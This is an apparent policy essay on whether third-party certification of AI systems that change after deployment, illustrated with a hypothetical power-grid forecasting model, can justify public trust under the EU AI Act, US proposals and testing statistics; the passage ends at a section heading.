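# Third-party certification of AI systems that change after deployment, and whether it can justify public trust

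## What a safety certificate claims and when it deserves trust

A safety certificate is a written statement, by a body independent of both maker and buyer, that something meets stated requirements. Aerospace, nuclear power, food and medical devices all have certification schemes, mostly because regulators demand them. Artificial intelligence has come to certification later. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation talked to experts in other sectors for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It reported that certification had consistently been one of the last parts of governance to mature, because principles, standards and ways of testing have to come first.

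Legislators are acting before AI reaches that stage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Miranda Bogen and two co-authors, September 2026) describes many new state laws, federal bills and industry proposals. Some call for audits of particular uses of AI. Others would develop a field of outside assessors who certify models against specific claims, or have a government body approve systems before release.

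Certifying an AI system is harder than certifying a kettle, because the system may behave differently months after an assessor examines it. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) describe a machine-learning model that the grocery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. An assessment had found the model's predictions reliable. In March 2020 the pandemic changed people's shopping habits, and the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent.

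Suppose a software company builds a model to help balance a regional power grid and sells it to the grid operator. The model forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms over the next few hours, and recommends how much reserve generation to keep ready. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, or the frequency drifts and protective equipment starts to cut off power stations and neighbourhoods. Two million people live with the result, though they chose neither the company nor the operator.

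### Who assesses, and what they do

The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that somebody has stated. It could be an exact limit on forecast error or a loose instruction to manage risks appropriately, and an assessor can attest that either has been met.

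The software company makes a first-party assessment when it checks its own grid model or brings in a consultant who works under its control, so an "external audit" in a press release may actually be first-party. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the grid operator. ISO also counts regulators as second parties when they enforce consumer protection law, although most people would think of a government inspector as a clear outsider. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. ISO distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result. An independent assessor may still lack impartiality if it wants the developer's next contract.

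Public debate often uses "test", "audit" and "certification" loosely, as if they were interchangeable. A test determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as running the grid model on ten years of past weather and measuring its errors. AI researchers usually call this an evaluation, and it produces a score without a ruling on whether the score is good enough. An audit compares evidence with requirements fixed beforehand. The auditor may never run the model, because reading incident logs and interviewing engineers can be enough. Certification comes last, when a third party reviews the evidence, decides whether the requirements are met, and issues a statement in its own name. When the developer makes the same statement about its own product, ISO calls it a declaration.

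An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* records that a single organisation has been the international authority for accreditation since 1 January 2026. Accreditors examine the certifier but not the grid model, so an accredited certificate does not provide a second opinion on the model.

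Every certificate has a limited scope, so an assessor who vouched for the forecasts has not vouched for the recommendations about reserve. A certificate also carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, as ISO notes in its definition of the term.

### Products, processes and management systems

A product certificate for the grid model would state that a specific version and configuration met specific requirements. Most people imagine this kind of certificate when they hear that an AI system is "certified".

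An assessor can also certify the way a company develops its software, such as whether engineers analyse hazards before they write code and who has to sign off a release. Careful methods tend to yield safer products, though they sometimes produce a bad one. For faults too rare to show up in testing, they may be the best evidence available. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from a group of academics, auditors and companies, cites the safety-critical software standard IEC 61508 as an area where structured risk assessment has a long and effective record.

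A management-system certificate is even less directly about the AI system. It covers the organisation's policies, who is responsible for what, how it reviews risks and how it corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known certifiable standard for AI, is a management-system standard. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, published by the AIQI Consortium, an industry consortium, explains that the assessment covers the management system, whereas the EU's AI Act deals with the safety of individual AI systems. The certificate can cover a single department. A new firm may even obtain one before it is fully operational, provided that it has policies and procedures and can show them. The software company could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before its grid model had made any forecasts.

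People have misunderstood food safety certification in the same way. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, from the International Accreditation Forum and ISO, states that a certified food safety management system does not mean that anyone has certified the food itself, or that the company will never have to recall it.

The Certification Working Group found that management and governance standards for AI, at least in early drafts, dealt mainly with how organisations make and carry out decisions, and gave no clear direction on whether to aim for safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. Under such standards, two grid-software firms could run equally well-managed programmes, even if one aimed to prevent blackouts and the other to spend as little as possible on reserve capacity.

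A management certificate still has one advantage for a system that keeps changing. It covers the people who will handle the next version, whereas a product certificate describes a version that may be gone by next month. ISO (2025) has also set rules, in ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue management certificates, including how they carry out follow-up audits and when they suspend or withdraw a certificate. But according to the AIQI Consortium, no widely adopted standard yet deals fully with keeping performance steady when a company retrains a model. An auditor can therefore confirm that the company has a retraining procedure, but has much less basis for judging whether the procedure is any good.

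### How a certified system changes

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after deployment through learning, updates, or new tools and permissions. Its opposite is a locked system, whose learned parameters are fixed before release and change only through a new version.

The most common arrangement is periodic retraining. Every month, engineers at the software company retrain the grid model on the latest demand data and release the result. An assessor could test each release and compare it with the last one, but the comparison is difficult. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts in 2022, including machine-learning engineers, auditors and academics, and heard that even specialists struggle to tell whether a new batch of data has changed a system slightly or substantially. Some organisations avoid retraining for this reason, which keeps the certificate valid but leaves an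 ageing model in service.

If the grid model instead learns continuously, adjusting its parameters after every hour of operation, the assessor has no fixed version to certify and may not have time to find out what changed before the next update. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said that most AI systems did not yet learn this way.

An AI system can change just as much while its model stays fixed. Suppose the grid operator gives the model a memory of earlier shifts, then a live weather feed, then permission to start reserve power stations without an engineer's approval. The model's parameters are still identical to those the assessor tested, but a bad forecast that an engineer might have dismissed can now start a reserve station.

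Even if a system is locked and gains no new powers, its test results can go out of date because the conditions around it change. This is called drift, and it is what happened at Instacart. The property company Zillow had a worse case. Its model overestimated the value of houses because nobody had adjusted it to a changing market, and Zillow lost $304 million before closing its house-buying business in 2021. For the grid model, a few winters of new heat pumps and electric cars might be enough to make the test results out of date.

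ISO's vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms the truth of a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The people on the grid care about next winter, but most of the assessor's evidence concerns last winter. The more a system changes, the less that evidence supports a claim about how it will perform next winter.

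### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for two decades that public debate focuses too much on trust and too little on trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude people hold, while trustworthiness is a fact about whoever or whatever they rely on. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that audit deserves its association with trust only because, done well, it can reveal who is trustworthy and who is not. Audit that encourages people to trust the untrustworthy is not worth having. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) therefore aims for "well placed trust and well placed mistrust" rather than more trust for its own sake. A survey finding that a certification label made people feel better about the grid model would not, by itself, count in the label's favour.

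We cannot infer trust from people's continued use of electricity. O'Neill (2002) points out in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that when people cannot opt out of something, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. People cannot opt out of most critical infrastructure.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) offers something close to a test for whether trust is warranted. In the paper's account, trust in an AI model is always trust that the model will keep to some contract, meaning any stated or implied expectation of how it will behave. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would, at least in principle, lower the trust. The paper gives the example of a user who trusts a model because of its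 polished interface. The model may well be good, since a developer with money for design probably had money for engineering too. But if someone secretly spoiled its predictions, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted.

The same question applies to certificates. Trust based on a certificate is warranted if the assessor would have refused to issue it had someone quietly degraded the grid model before the assessment. If the company would have received it anyway, the certificate is no better a reason for trust than the polished interface, even if the model happens to be excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate, meaning that it matches how good the system is, without being warranted. This can happen when people judge a system correctly by luck.

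The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust is sometimes justified even when the trustee is not trustworthy. For example, a householder who relies on a careful assessor's certificate for a model with a hidden flaw has made a reasonable mistake. A certificate can therefore deserve trust and still turn out to be wrong, because whether it deserves trust depends on the procedure behind it.

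Some philosophers would object to the idea of trusting a grid model at all. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, which for Jones include firms and government bodies. For certification, this objection is mostly a useful correction. Jacovi and Miller themselves describe trust based on a model's external record as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. They also say that when an expert's opinion replaces the public's own judgement, whether the expert is trustworthy is a question of trust between people.

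### Five conditions

A certificate justifies confidence in the grid model to the extent that it meets five conditions.

1. The standard tracks safety. O'Neill complains that institutions choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure. Average forecast error is easy to measure, but blackouts come from the error on the coldest evening of the year. A narrow scope does similar damage. Bogen and co-authors cite New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave.

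2. The evidence supports the claim. Jacovi and Miller ask that test data represent the conditions the system will meet, and that a good score really imply the ability to keep the contract. Rare cases are the usual gap. One of Brecker and colleagues' interviewees described a health system that counted steps to detect illnesses and did well in testing. In service it met a patient whose rare illness produced an unfamiliar way of moving, and the developers first blamed the hardware.

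3. The assessor is honest and competent. Accreditation helps, but it also moves the question up a level, to who checks the accreditor. O'Neill thinks that "who will guard the guardians?" has no complete answer, and that people need trust precisely because every guarantee is incomplete. How assessors earn their money matters here as well.

4. The claim still holds of the running system. An audit manager told Brecker and colleagues that having looked at a system and found it fine is no ground for saying that it will stay fine.

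5. Outsiders can check it. Publishing documents is only a start, because, as O'Neill argues, they are often inaccessible or unintelligible to people with less time or knowledge. Few householders will ever read a report on reserve margins. A university engineer or a consumer group might, if they can get hold of the test methods and the results.

Doing well on one condition does little to make up for failing another. If an honest assessor with excellent data certifies the grid model against a standard that has nothing to do with blackouts, the certificate is little evidence that the model won't cause one. No real certificate will meet all five conditions perfectly, but imperfect certificates can still be worth considering. The practical question is how much a given certificate should change a reasonable person's opinion.

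### How much a certificate should change one's mind

Some invented numbers help. Suppose that developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 800 are safe, and that the assessor passes 95 per cent of the safe ones. The remaining unknown is the share of unsafe systems that also pass; call it q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a certified system is safe is

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × q)

| | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
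|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe systems that pass (q) | 20% | 80% |
| Safe systems certified | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe systems certified | 40 | 160 |
| Chance that a certified system is safe | 95% | about 83% |
| Chance that a refused system is unsafe | 80% | 50% |

Before any assessment, the system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The strict assessor's certificate raises that to 95 per cent. The lenient assessor's certificate adds less than three points, although its wording may be identical and both assessors pass safe systems at the same rate. If q, the share of unsafe systems that pass, reached 95 per cent, safe and unsafe systems would pass equally often and the certificate would carry no information. The assessor could still truthfully report that four out of five systems it certified were safe.

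The result also depends on the share of submitted systems that are safe. If only half were safe, a system certified by the strict assessor would have about an 83 per cent chance of being safe, the same as one certified by the lenient assessor when more of the submitted systems were safe. A certificate for a new and poorly understood kind of system therefore justifies less confidence than the same assessor's certificate for a mature one.

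All these figures are for the day of the assessment. Suppose each monthly update to the grid model has a 2 per cent chance of making a safe model unsafe, and no update makes an unsafe model safe. After twelve updates, the chance that a model certified by the strict assessor is safe will have fallen from 95 per cent to about 75 per cent, which is lower than the 80 per cent chance for an unexamined system on assessment day.

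The number that matters most, q, is also the one outsiders are least likely to know. Developers can be expected to complain when an assessor fails a safe system, but they have no reason to report that an unsafe one passed. O'Neill observes that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness for it to succeed. Jacovi and Miller suggest measuring warranted trust by handicapping a model and seeing whether people's trust falls. An accreditation body could test assessors in a similar way by submitting versions of the grid model with known faults, without announcing which they are, and counting how many are certified.

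## Where the law requires an outside assessor

The law often does not require an outside assessor for AI in critical infrastructure. The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies some AI in power grids and water supplies as "high-risk", the most heavily regulated category that companies may still sell. Even so, the company that builds such a system checks it alone.

The Act uses two lists to define high-risk AI. Annex III lists uses, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and AI can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product they cover. The grid model falls under none of the Annex I laws, so it can only be high-risk because of its use.

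### Which grid software is high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, revised the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

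An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends for it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. For the grid model, the software company is the provider and the grid operator is the deployer. The software company's description of its product in manuals and sales material therefore largely determines whether the high-risk rules apply.

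The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the category further. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Its operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that member states confer under a separate directive on resilience. Identical software falls outside the category if its operator lacks that status. Operators do not have to tell suppliers their status, though they can ask for high-risk compliance when they buy.

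Some of the distinctions in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page of examples are very fine. AI systems that adjust traffic lights, sense pressure in a drinking-water network or translate between a transport control centre and drivers are high-risk. A system that analyses traffic flow without changing any lights is not high-risk. A system that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is also not high-risk, because other safety systems keep working independently. On the electricity grid, a system that detects anomalies in operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them so that a human operator can check them. In practice, it may be hard to tell which of these two kinds of system an operator has bought.

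Most of what the grid model does seems to be unregulated. The Commission excludes demand forecasting where other systems handle the core safety functions, and it excludes assistants that predict consumption and make recommendations. One of its examples is close to the grid model. It is a human-supervised AI system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and the market, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still excludes the system because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

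That reading is debatable. Under the amended Act, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if its maker sells it as an optimisation tool. A bad enough forecast on the coldest evening of the year could contribute to a blackout, and blackouts can kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment. The draft guidelines date from May 2026, before the two institutions signed the amendments in July, so the Commission may revise its examples. For now, a provider can cite an official example to support treating its forecasting tool as ordinary software.

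The answer would probably change if the grid operator let the model start reserve power stations without an engineer's approval, because the model would then act on the grid as a traffic-light controller acts on the road. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The grid operator could therefore become responsible for assessing software that it did not write. The original developer would have to supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The developer does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, and careful companies will presumably put this in their contracts.

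### How a provider assesses itself

If the grid model does count as high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 require a risk-management process, suitable training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system. No article sets a maximum forecast error or a tolerable risk of blackouts, so somebody has to judge what "appropriate" means for a grid.

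Under Article 43(2), providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess those systems themselves. They follow a procedure called internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (European Commission, *Article 43*). A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under EU law. The Omnibus replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 but did not change paragraph 2, so this rule still applies.

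*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, lists the three checks that make up internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system in service match the documentation. The documentation must include test results, so the procedure does involve evidence about the model itself, but the company that produced the evidence also reviews it.

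The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. Under the Act, the provider uses the marking only to indicate that its system conforms, though many people may take it for official approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the marking. The grid model's marking would have no number, but few householders would notice that, and fewer would know what it meant.

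Providers of most Annex III systems have to register them in an EU database before selling them. Providers of critical infrastructure systems instead register them at national level under Article 49(5), which the European Commission's *Article 49* page gives in its amended form. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database tell these providers to contact their national authorities. Police and migration systems do go into the EU database, but in a secure section that the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Article 49(5) does not settle whether the public may see the national registers, so people served by the grid cannot count on finding the model in any public list. If the provider has concluded that its forecasting tool is not a safety component, it will generally have nothing to register anywhere.

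Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If those do not exist yet, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, an outside assessor called a notified body has to assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The provider of the grid model, by contrast, assesses itself even when there are no standards, with only loosely worded requirements to follow.

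A grid-software company also has no notified body it could use. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The codes cover AI in regulated products and three kinds of biometric system. Further codes describe the underlying technology, including systems that learn from their environment and "agentic AI", so legislators expected assessors to deal with adaptive systems. But no code covers electricity, water or road traffic. A cautious company could still hire a private certifier to examine its grid model, but the certificate would have no formal role in the Act's procedure.

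The Commission could change this without a new Act, because Article 43(6) empowers it to involve notified bodies in assessing AI systems for critical infrastructure and the other Annex III uses. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until it uses this power, national market surveillance authorities provide the main outside check, after release. The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems built on general-purpose models, but left those in critical infrastructure to the national authorities.

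### AI inside regulated products

A company that builds AI into a medical device is much more likely to need an outside assessor. AI comes under Annex I of the AI Act if it is a listed product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. The provider then follows the procedure in that law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. A notified body is involved in assessing most medical devices that rely on AI.

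Oddly, the rules can treat two AI safety components in the same power station differently. Because the EU's law on pressure equipment is one of the listed product laws, a component that protects a boiler from overpressure could need a notified body's assessment, while one that protects the stability of the whole grid would not. If a system falls under both annexes, the provider follows the product procedure.

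Even listed products do not always need an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, and the Omnibus makes clear that adding AI does not remove this option. To use it for a product with AI, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of these AI standards do not exist yet, so the option has little practical value for now.

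The Omnibus also allows a notified body that already assesses lifts or medical devices to assess the AI in them, if its existing designation covered certain requirements of the AI Act. The body has until late January 2028, 18 months from 27 July 2026, to apply for designation under the Act itself.

Cars, aircraft and trains are in a separate part of Annex I, where very little of the AI Act applies directly. Legislators instead want the Act's requirements added to each sector's own rules over time. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group after complaints that manufacturers faced two overlapping regimes. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028.

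### When the rules start, and why they are late

The table sets out the assessor and the start date for four kinds of AI system.

| AI system | Who assesses it before release | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a power grid | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | The provider if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
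| Safety component in a medical device | Usually a notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in an aircraft | The aviation authority | When aviation rules take up the requirements |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The law firm Cooley notes that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

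Missing standards were the main reason. Harmonised standards turn words such as "appropriate" into something an engineer can check, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's quality management system and has the usual limits of a management standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists a draft standard on logging for publication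 on 30 May 2027, about six months before providers of grid systems have to comply.

A shortage of authorities and assessors added to the delay. The European Commission reported in its proposal for the Omnibus that member states had been slow to designate both. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that even the new dates leave enough time. It expects bottlenecks because member states must designate assessors before they can examine devices, and each assessment is more complicated without harmonised standards. The shortage is a good reason to postpone the rules for medical devices. It is a weaker reason for power grids, where the procedure uses no notified bodies, though member states still need authorities to supervise the providers.

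The Commission estimated that the delay would also save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). It made no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Industry groups broadly welcomed the postponement, and some telecoms companies wanted a longer one. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to it, and other civil society groups had called for a halt to any reopening of the Act. The Commission had proposed that the rules should start a set period after it confirmed that standards were available, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the rules could still take effect before the standards are available.

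Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. If a provider sells at least one unit of a type and model before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How long the grid model stays exempt will depend largely on whether monthly retraining or a new permission counts as a significant change. (The Act uses a similar test, "substantial modification", to decide when an assessed system needs a new assessment.) A company that sells its model in November 2027 has a reason to leave the basic design unchanged for years, even if changing it would be better for the grid.

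### Who signs off in aviation, road vehicles, nuclear power and electricity

Supporters of self-assessment often point out that infrastructure already has its own regulators. How reassuring this is depends on what those regulators approve.

In aviation, a public authority approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency does this in the EU, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does it in the United States. The certificate covers the whole aircraft, so neither agency can ignore AI that the aircraft's safety depends on. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, but without disturbing the sector's existing assessment procedures. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance treats locked AI and AI that keeps learning in operation as separate problems.

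Whether a road vehicle needs outside assessment depends on where it is sold. In the EU, a manufacturer needs type-approval from a national authority, which relies on tests by a designated technical service. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects after sale and can order a recall, but it does not approve models beforehand.

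Nuclear regulators license the operator of a plant. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator to justify the plant in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and can withhold permission for important modifications. In the United States, the operator needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval for changes that could undermine the safety analysis behind its licence. AI in a reactor's protection system would therefore face close examination, though mostly as part of the operator's case for the plant. An AI tool that helps schedule maintenance might get very little attention.

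Electricity grids have the weakest outside check on software. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory once a federal regulator approves them. NERC certifies individual control-room operators and the organisations that balance and operate the transmission grid. Regional bodies audit compliance. Forecasting models do not need a certificate. European grid operators are similarly responsible for keeping the system secure and generally choose their own forecasting tools.

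An aviation authority can keep an aircraft on the ground if it doubts the flight software. A grid regulator mostly learns that a forecasting model is bad from the operator's results, and the first clear sign may be a disturbance on the grid. The operator has strong reasons to avoid blackouts and will probably test the model before relying on it. But this is only a second-party assessment, and the operator may not have access to the model's training data or code.

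### The United States

The United States has no general statute like the AI Act. For critical infrastructure, the closest federal initiative is a "profile" planned by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would adapt the general advice in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to that sector. The framework is voluntary, so a profile would bind a power company only if a regulator adopted it or a contract referred to it. However, companies sometimes treat NIST's advice as the standard that a court or an insurer will expect.

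The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also not an Act of Congress, so by itself it cannot require a grid operator that has not joined it to bring in an outside assessor.

State legislators have focused on the companies that build AI models. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Neither a firm that makes specialised grid software nor a power company would normally be one of them. The audits could still matter indirectly if the software firm built its product on a frontier model, but they would provide little evidence of whether the grid forecasts stay accurate in a cold January.

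Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, certification would be voluntary. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most accommodating certifier. Virginia HB 797 appears to follow a similar model of independent verification. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state from 2027 and would give people a way to report misconduct, but it would not require any grid operator to have an audit.

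A US grid operator must meet NERC's reliability standards, but neither the Illinois audits nor the Californian proposals require it to have an outsider assess its AI. In the EU, an operator's supplier may at least have to document an assessment of a high-risk system, even if it writes the assessment itself.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than outside assessment, which matters when a company retrains its model every month and would otherwise have to wait for an assessor. The developer also knows its system better than any outsider could. Costs are easy to underestimate. When the Commission first proposed the AI Act, it estimated companies' compliance costs and administrative burden at no more than €10,000, and it has since conceded that several of its estimates may have been too low.

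A stronger argument against requiring outside assessment is that few people understand both machine learning and power systems, and many of them already work for developers or grid operators. If the EU suddenly required an outside assessment of every high-risk infrastructure system, inexperienced assessors might pass bad systems or delay good ones. A lenient certificate from an overworked assessor could be worse than an honest declaration from the developer, because people would give the certificate more weight.

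A provider that assesses itself must still keep documentation that an authority can demand, and it risks fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its main obligations. If it expects an inspection after an accident, it has some reason to assess itself honestly beforehand.

The provider makes many decisions alone. It describes the intended purpose, which largely determines whether the system is high-risk. It also decides what counts as appropriate accuracy, reviews its own evidence and applies the CE marking. Even an honest company can carry a mistaken assumption, such as that extreme cold is too rare to matter, through every step without anyone outside the company questioning it. An outside assessor might question the assumption, although it could also make the same mistake.

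Fines and inspections after release also work better for kettles than for power grids. An authority can order a recall of a faulty kettle after the first few injuries. A fault in the grid model may show up only once, during a blackout affecting two million people, and an operator that depends on the model may struggle to switch it off.

The argument from existing regulators is convincing for aircraft, where an authority would examine flight software anyway and a second assessment under the AI Act might add little. It is much less convincing for electricity, because the regulators there mainly oversee operators and nobody outside the two companies has to examine the model. The rules also contribute to the shortage of assessors, since certifiers have little reason to train specialists in grid AI when no law creates demand for them and notified bodies cannot be designated for the work.

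Requiring full third-party assessment of every infrastructure system would probably be a mistake at present, but the EU could adapt the more modest approach it already uses for biometrics. Grid-software companies could assess themselves where they follow complete harmonised standards, and would need an outside assessor where standards are missing. Because so few standards are in place, this would initially require many outside assessments, so the Commission might begin with AI that can act on the grid without a person's approval. That would cover the grid model once it could start power stations by itself, but not the version that only advises engineers.

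## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

Before the software company releases its grid model, someone has to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough. Whether that person works for the company or an outside certifier, the evidence is much the same and includes test results, simulations, perhaps a few mathematical proofs, and records of how the engineers worked. A careful developer also writes a safety case, as British nuclear operators do, to show how this evidence supports a conclusion about safety.

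### The evidence

A statistical test involves running the model on many cases and counting the failures. One case might be a past winter evening, and a failure might be a forecast that would have left the operator short of reserve. The assessor and the company need to agree on what counts as a failure before the test, because awkward results are tempting to explain away afterwards.

Simulation lets engineers test cases that are missing from the historical record. They can switch off a large power station during a cold spell as often as they like to see how the grid model responds, which nobody would do on a real grid. However, a simulated grid behaves only in ways its designers thought of, and thousands of variations on one storm are much less informative than the same number of different storms.

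Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every input in a stated range. Engineers could prove that the grid software never recommends less reserve than a fixed minimum, however strange the forecast. They could not prove that the forecasts are accurate, because no formula defines what demand will be tomorrow. Verification also scales badly to large models, and for open-ended tasks it is hard to write down what "correct" means. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) discuss both difficulties in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a paper on AI in physical systems such as self-driving cars. They would use proofs mainly for smaller components whose correct behaviour someone can specify. They also warn that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system is safe. In the grid example, the control room's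 software could read a perfect demand forecast in the wrong units.

Process records include the hazards the engineers considered, the history of changes, and the tests that failed. They can expose carelessness that a good test score hides. But nobody has a convincing formula for how much a thorough design review lowers the chance of a blackout, so the assessor has to use the tests to estimate a failure rate.

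### How many failure-free tests are enough

Call each occasion on which a system has to do its job a demand, and suppose that each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free demands, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

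| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the system meets the claim, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand, as with the strict and lenient certifiers earlier.

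A good system can also fail the test. If the claim is one failure in 10,000 demands and the system's true failure rate is a third of that, it still has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 demands. After one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the assessor would need about 47,000 demands in total to support the same claim. If the company fixes the fault instead, the result strictly applies only to the old version, and how much of it carries over to the new one is a separate problem.

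Testing enough to support a moderate claim is feasible, since a computer can run 30,000 simulated demands overnight. But it is easy to count the wrong thing. A grid model that forecasts every 15 minutes makes about 350,000 forecasts in ten years, but neighbouring forecasts are far from independent because they share the same weather. A perfect record therefore does not establish a failure rate below one in 100,000, as it would if the forecasts were independent. Blackouts are also most likely on a few very cold evenings. If there were three of those each winter, the ten-year record would contain only 30 relevant demands, and the upper bound on the failure rate for such an evening would be 10 per cent.

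### Littlewood and Strigini on very high reliability

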